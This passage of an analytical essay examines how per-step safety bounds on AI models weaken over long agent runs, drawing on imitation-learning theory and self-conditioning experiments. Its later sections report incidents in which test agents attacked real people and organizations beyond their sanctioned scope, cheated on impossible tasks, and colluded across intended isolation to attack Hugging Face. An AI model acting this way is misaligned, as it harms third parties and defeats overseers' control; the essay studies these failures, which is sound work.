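Defenders can answer that a large cluster of failures is also much easier to detect. Suppose one in 1,000 people who receive a bad answer reports it. If independent failures occur once a day, the company gets about one report every 2.7 years, and nobody would see a pattern. If a flaw causes a million failures a day, the company gets a report about every 86 seconds. Fixing the flaw after two hours would limit it to about 83,000 failures, instead of the million it would cause in a full day. Early detection therefore reduces the expected number of failures.

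One fix can also reach every copy of a hosted model at once, far faster than anyone could correct a million careless human advisers. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt on a Sunday night, and the 2025 changes to Grok's instructions each lasted less than a day. Axios quotes a post from Grok's account crediting X's millions of users with helping xAI find problems quickly.

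This defense is convincing for faults that are obvious in a single reply, as in the "white genocide" posts. It is weaker for flattery, which users may enjoy, and for a small drop in quality, which can't be seen in any single reply. A fix also can't undo advice that people have already followed, or change copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Shared configurations also help attackers, because a jailbreak that works on one copy is likely to work on all of them until the company changes something.

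Companies can limit the size of a cluster of failures by releasing changes gradually. If a new configuration handles only 1% of a billion daily queries at first, a flaw that makes one query in a thousand fail causes 10,000 failures on the first day instead of a million. With one report per 1,000 failures, the company would still receive about ten reports. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts, longer trial periods and broader tests for changes that might make Claude Code less capable. A gradual release only helps if the company measures the right thing during the trial. OpenAI gave the flattering GPT-4o a small release of this kind, an A/B test, before launching it.

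## Chaining: what happens to the anchor over many steps

Chaining means feeding a model's outputs back to it as later inputs. For example, when an agent calls its model 500 times, each output becomes part of the context for the next call. Chaining weakens any guarantee that covers only single answers, because 500 small departures from the prior can all lead in the same direction. A run can end with a result that would almost never occur under the prior, even if every output along the way looked ordinary.

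### How limits on single steps add up

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Dividing the deployed model's product by the prior's gives the ratio for the whole run. Observations, such as the contents of a file, cancel out because the same environment responds to both models. If the ratio at every step is at most R, the ratio for a run of T steps is therefore at most Rᵀ. With R = 2, that limit is about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps. If the prior would produce an outcome in one run in a trillion, the bound on the deployed model's probability of producing it exceeds 1 after 40 steps, and so rules out nothing.

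A quantilizer can reach this ceiling. If the prior is evenly split between two actions at each of 50 steps, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the one with the higher score. It therefore follows the same path every time, although the prior would follow that path only about once in 10¹⁵ runs. Someone who inspected any single step would see an action that the prior takes half the time.

KL budgets add up over the steps of a run, just as divergences do over the tokens of an answer, so a budget of 0.02 nats per step allows 10 nats over 500 steps. The table shows the highest probability each kind of limit allows for an event with a base rate of 10⁻¹² per run.

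| Steps | Ceiling with a ratio bound of 2 per step | Total KL budget at 0.02 nats per step | Ceiling with that KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.02 nats | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 nats | 0.9% |
| 50 | 100% | 1 nat | 4.3% |
| 500 | 100% | 10 nats | 39% |
| 1,400 | 100% | 28 nats | 100% |

The KL budget seems to hold up better in long runs only because it is much tighter here. A ratio bound of 2 allows up to 0.69 nats per step, about 35 times the KL budget's 0.02. A ratio bound of 1.02 is a fairer comparison. It compounds to about 20,000 over 500 steps, which keeps the event's probability below 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the KL budget allows up to 39%.

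These ceilings apply to harm that depends on the whole path. If one action does all the damage, and the prior gives it a probability of at most b in every context the agent can reach, the deployed agent's chance of taking it during T steps is at most T · R · b, where R is the ratio bound. For 500 steps, an R of 2 and a b of 10⁻¹², that is at most one in a billion. But it is hard to guarantee such a small b in every context, because a series of ordinary steps can lead to one where the prior itself makes the action likely.

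### Anchoring whole trajectories

The obvious fix is to limit how far the model can depart from the prior over the whole run instead of at each step. If no trajectory is more than R times as likely as it is under the prior, the probability of any category of bad trajectories is at most R · b regardless of the run's length, where b is now the base rate per run.

Best-of-N sampling can provide this guarantee if the service applies it to complete runs. Each result then takes N full runs, and the rejected runs must have no lasting effects. A service can do this when drafting a report, since it can discard the drafts it rejects, but not when a run sends emails that can't be recalled.

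A limit on whole runs also restricts good outcomes. If a task takes 100 correct steps and the original model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in only 0.0027% of runs. Choosing the best of 100 complete runs raises this to at most 0.27%. If the service instead draws two options at every step and always picks a correct one when there is one, each step succeeds 99% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 37% of the time, nearly 14,000 times the original rate, using 200 single-step draws. A harmful path could gain as much if the scoring program happened to favor it, so the compounding that makes agents useful also weakens the anchor.

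According to MIRI, Jessica Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The guarantee still holds if the rounds are separate and their harms add up, because each round then does at most 1/q times the harm the prior would have done. It fails if one decision changes the options at the next, or if the harm comes from a combination of decisions.

Quantilization has an extension to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that could follow. The extension limits how often the agent visits each state, compared with a trusted reference policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. With Z(s) for the agent's share of time in state s and Z₀(s) for the reference policy's share, both giving less weight to later steps,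 it maximizes

average reward − η · maxₛ Z(s)/Z₀(s)

where η is the price of departing from the reference. If the largest ratio is 10, a state with a one-in-a-million share under the reference policy has at most a ten-in-a-million share under the agent's, however long the run. A computer can find the best policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

This guarantee covers penalties attached to individual states. To cover harm that takes three separate mistakes, the state description would have to include how many mistakes the agent has already made. The method also needs a complete, finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for an agent on the open internet.

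Cohen and colleagues' lifetime KL budget also covers whole trajectories, and it must hold for anything the agent might observe. They describe the divergence as the evidence an observer would expect to gain that the new policy, rather than the prior, is choosing the actions. At 0.02 nats per step, an observer who starts at even odds would typically reach odds of only 1.02 to 1 in favor of the new policy after one step, but about 22,000 to 1 after 500. A monitor that reads whole trajectories can therefore detect drift too small to see in any single output.

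### A harm that needs three slips

Serious damage may take several slips. An agent might misread an instruction, skip a check and then delete the wrong files. Suppose a harm needs three slips in the same run, each slip has a one-in-a-million probability at every step, and a service handles 10 million runs of 1,000 steps a day.

If the slips are independent, about one run in six billion ends in harm, or 0.6 harms a year. There are about 166 million ways to choose three steps out of 1,000, and the chance of slips at any particular three is 10⁻¹⁸.

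If the first slip raises the probability of later ones to 0.1 per step for the rest of the run, there are about 9,800 harms a day. About one run in 1,000, or 10,000 runs a day, has at least one slip. Two more slips then take 20 more steps on average, so almost all of these runs end in harm. The exceptions are mostly runs where the first slip came near the end. The table gives the results for smaller increases.

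| Probability of a slip per step after the first one | Expected harms |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (independent slips) | 0.6 a year |
| 10⁻⁵ | 60 a year |
| 10⁻⁴ | 16 a day |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 a day |
| 0.01 | 8,000 a day |
| 0.1 | 9,800 a day |

A tester who checks single steps with an error-free history would measure the same rate, one in a million, in every row. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about six million, but this difference appears only in the steps that follow a slip.

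Agents that correct themselves cause fewer harms. If an agent that has slipped undoes its mistake at the next step with probability 0.9, and otherwise slips again, only one first slip in 100 leads to two more. The 9,800 harms a day fall to about 100 a day, which is still far more than 0.6 a year.

Operators could also split each run into ten runs of 100 steps and start each with a fresh context. If that removed all effects of earlier slips, it would cut the harms about a hundredfold in the rows up to 10⁻⁴. In the last row it would only reduce them from 9,800 to about 8,000 a day, because two more slips are still likely within 100 steps.

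### Compounding error in imitation learning

Robotics researchers studied how one mistake leads to others long before language models became agents. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions, for example by predicting how a human driver would steer. Its training covers the situations the expert encountered, but a mistake may lead the program into unfamiliar ones, where it is more likely to go wrong again.

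In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if a program imitating an expert errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an ε of one in a million and 1,000 steps, that limit is an average of one mistake per run, compared with 0.001 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

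*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the T² growth to the program's inability to recover from mistakes. If it never recovers, a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on, for a total of about T²ε/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this growth can occur, so no better bound holds in general.

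The same pattern appears when the limit is on KL divergence. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) considers an imitator whose average divergence from the expert is at most ε nats per step, measured in the expert's situations. This is D(expert‖imitator), the direction that pretraining reduces. The imitator's loss of total reward is then at most

2√2 · r · √ε / (1 − γ)²

where r is the highest reward for one step and γ is a discount that makes 1/(1 − γ) the effective number of steps. If ε is a millionth of a nat and the effective number of steps is 100, the imitator could still lose about 28% of the highest possible total. The paper concludes that the dependence on the square of the horizon is inevitable in the worst case.

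If the program can recover from mistakes, the extra penalty grows linearly with the number of steps. Ross and colleagues show that if a wrong action adds a penalty of at most u when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra penalty for a run is at most u · T · ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. If recovery takes five steps, the 1,000-step example gives 0.005 instead of 1. Their training method, DAgger, has the program act while an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, then retrains the program on all the situations collected so far. They tested it on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, among other tasks.

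Pretraining resembles plain imitation, since the model predicts each token from text that people wrote, not from its own earlier output. But human writing also shows people noticing and fixing errors, so a language model may have more examples of recovery to copy than a driving program trained only on flawless driving. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which gives it practice in the situations it creates. The theory therefore allows both the first and last rows of the table, and only experiments can show which is closer to the truth.

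### Models that continue their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

If a model has the same probability a of getting each step right, its chance of completing t steps without an error is aᵗ. A model with 99% accuracy would have an even chance of lasting 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy would last about 690. Real models did much worse than their first-step accuracy suggested. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95% would get that result, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy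 must have dropped after the first step.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level because of the long context alone. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the effect of long context but not self-conditioning. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse as the share of errors rose.

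Self-conditioning is a problem for the anchoring claim because a faithful predictor should do it. A page of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums. A model that stays close to its prior would follow its own errors at least as readily as one that later training had moved away from it, because the prior depends on the context, which now contains those errors.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes these models toward a correct answer more than a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the context, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also weakened self-conditioning in models that don't reason first, but asking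 the models to check their answers did not fully solve it.

A related test measured how many steps a model could carry out within one answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error every 10,000 steps. That rate was low for 2025, but it is 100 times the rate assumed in the three-slip example.

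### Noticing and correcting errors

The running total is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one that simulates online shopping. Later work suggests that recovery depends on the task and what the agent has to remember. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models write down a counter at every step and read it back before adding one. Unlike the running total, the counter stayed correct over many steps, presumably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it. The paper also cites earlier research in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

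*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, distinguishes correction with outside feedback from correction without it. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test, gives an agent new information. If the model can only reread its own work, a second attempt doesn't reliably improve the answer and can make it worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at finding by themselves. If so, stronger models would make fewer initial errors but recover from a smaller share of them.

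For arithmetic, then, current reasoning models probably belong nearer the top of the three-slip table than the bottom. Misconduct is different, because an agent only corrects what it treats as a mistake. A wrong sum makes the task fail, but breaking a rule may help complete it, in which case neither the test results nor the agent's own reasoning will necessarily lead the agent to correct the violation.

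### Unsanctioned actions in security tests

The clearest recent evidence of misconduct by agents comes from tests of their hacking skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

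Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported no such actions in the 44 runs with the other five models.

The conditions were deliberately permissive, and some were faulty:

- AISI gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would.
- It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity.
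- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
- The agents received no specific instructions about what they could do on the internet, although OpenAI says the task did name the networks in scope and several systems that were off limits.

AISI points out that the faulty instructions don't fully explain this behavior, since some agents did it even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

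The ten runs also aren't independent events. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so its conduct in one run became part of the context of another. An ordinary margin of error around 10 out of 122 would therefore overstate how much the test shows.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time entirely in simulation. OpenAI, however, claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that in OpenAI's test Sol exceeded its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Since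 the two sets of tests gave conflicting results about whether the new model behaves better than an older one, the results must depend heavily on the situations the testers set up. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Multiplying these rates by ordinary traffic would therefore be a mistake. At 10 million runs a day, AISI's rate of about 8% would give 820,000 unsanctioned attacks daily, but AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Users of a real service hardly ever ask an agent to break into a network with the filters off. If one run in a million resembled AISI's test, and the agents behaved as they did there, about 0.8 runs a day would include unsanctioned actions. Nobody has measured what share of runs resemble the test, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how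 likely the behavior is in other contexts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research.

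OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents given these tasks usually looked for ways to cheat, and some of them discovered that they could leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR found that agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

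Here the chain ran from agent to agent. One agent set up the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others found it and wrote over a thousand messages. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together they reached milestones that METR believes none could have reached alone. A test of one properly isolated agent would not have included the messages that drew the others in.

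Among the agents that used the board, 58% joined the attack, compared with at most a few percent of all the agents launched. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

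At least one agent considered the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. So a bad context doesn't make bad conduct certain, even for agents on the same tasks. But that agent's refusal had little effect on an attack with some 700 participants.

### Weak anchors and unusual contexts

These incidents may have happened because training moved the models far from their priors, or because the agents reached contexts where such conduct was no longer atypical.

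The context may well explain the agents' behavior. They had already read and written a lot of text about breaking into systems, and a story about a hacker who finds the front door locked normally continues with the hacker trying a window. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations attempted it, so cheating is normal in that setting.

But context alone doesn't easily explain why the models differed so much. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five, while five other models never did on the same two challenges. Weaker models may have been unable to carry out such plans, and the faulty instructions may not have affected all the models equally. Still, training seems likely to reward the agents' persistence, since an agent that keeps trying solves more tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root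 cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior.

Both explanations could be true, since training that rewards persistence leads to longer runs, and longer runs reach stranger contexts. If context is most of the explanation, defenders can say that the anchor worked as described, because every output can be typical of its context. But the anchor then offered no protection when it mattered, because the agent's own outputs can make that context steadily worse.

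Defenders can fairly reply that ordinary work rarely creates such contexts. OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' coding agents found no real case at the highest severity level. Operators can also control much of what an agent encounters. AISI is restricting internet access in its exercises, adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and checking that tasks have a permitted solution. These measures don't depend on how close the model is to its prior.

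The developers could test the two explanations by running the pretrained models on the transcripts they have, up to the step before each unsanctioned action. If the pretrained model also makes that action likely, the context had already made it typical. If the pretrained model gives the action one chance in a million and the deployed model gives it one in three, training has made the action far more likely. Running the same comparison at every earlier step would show where in the trajectory the two models began to diverge.
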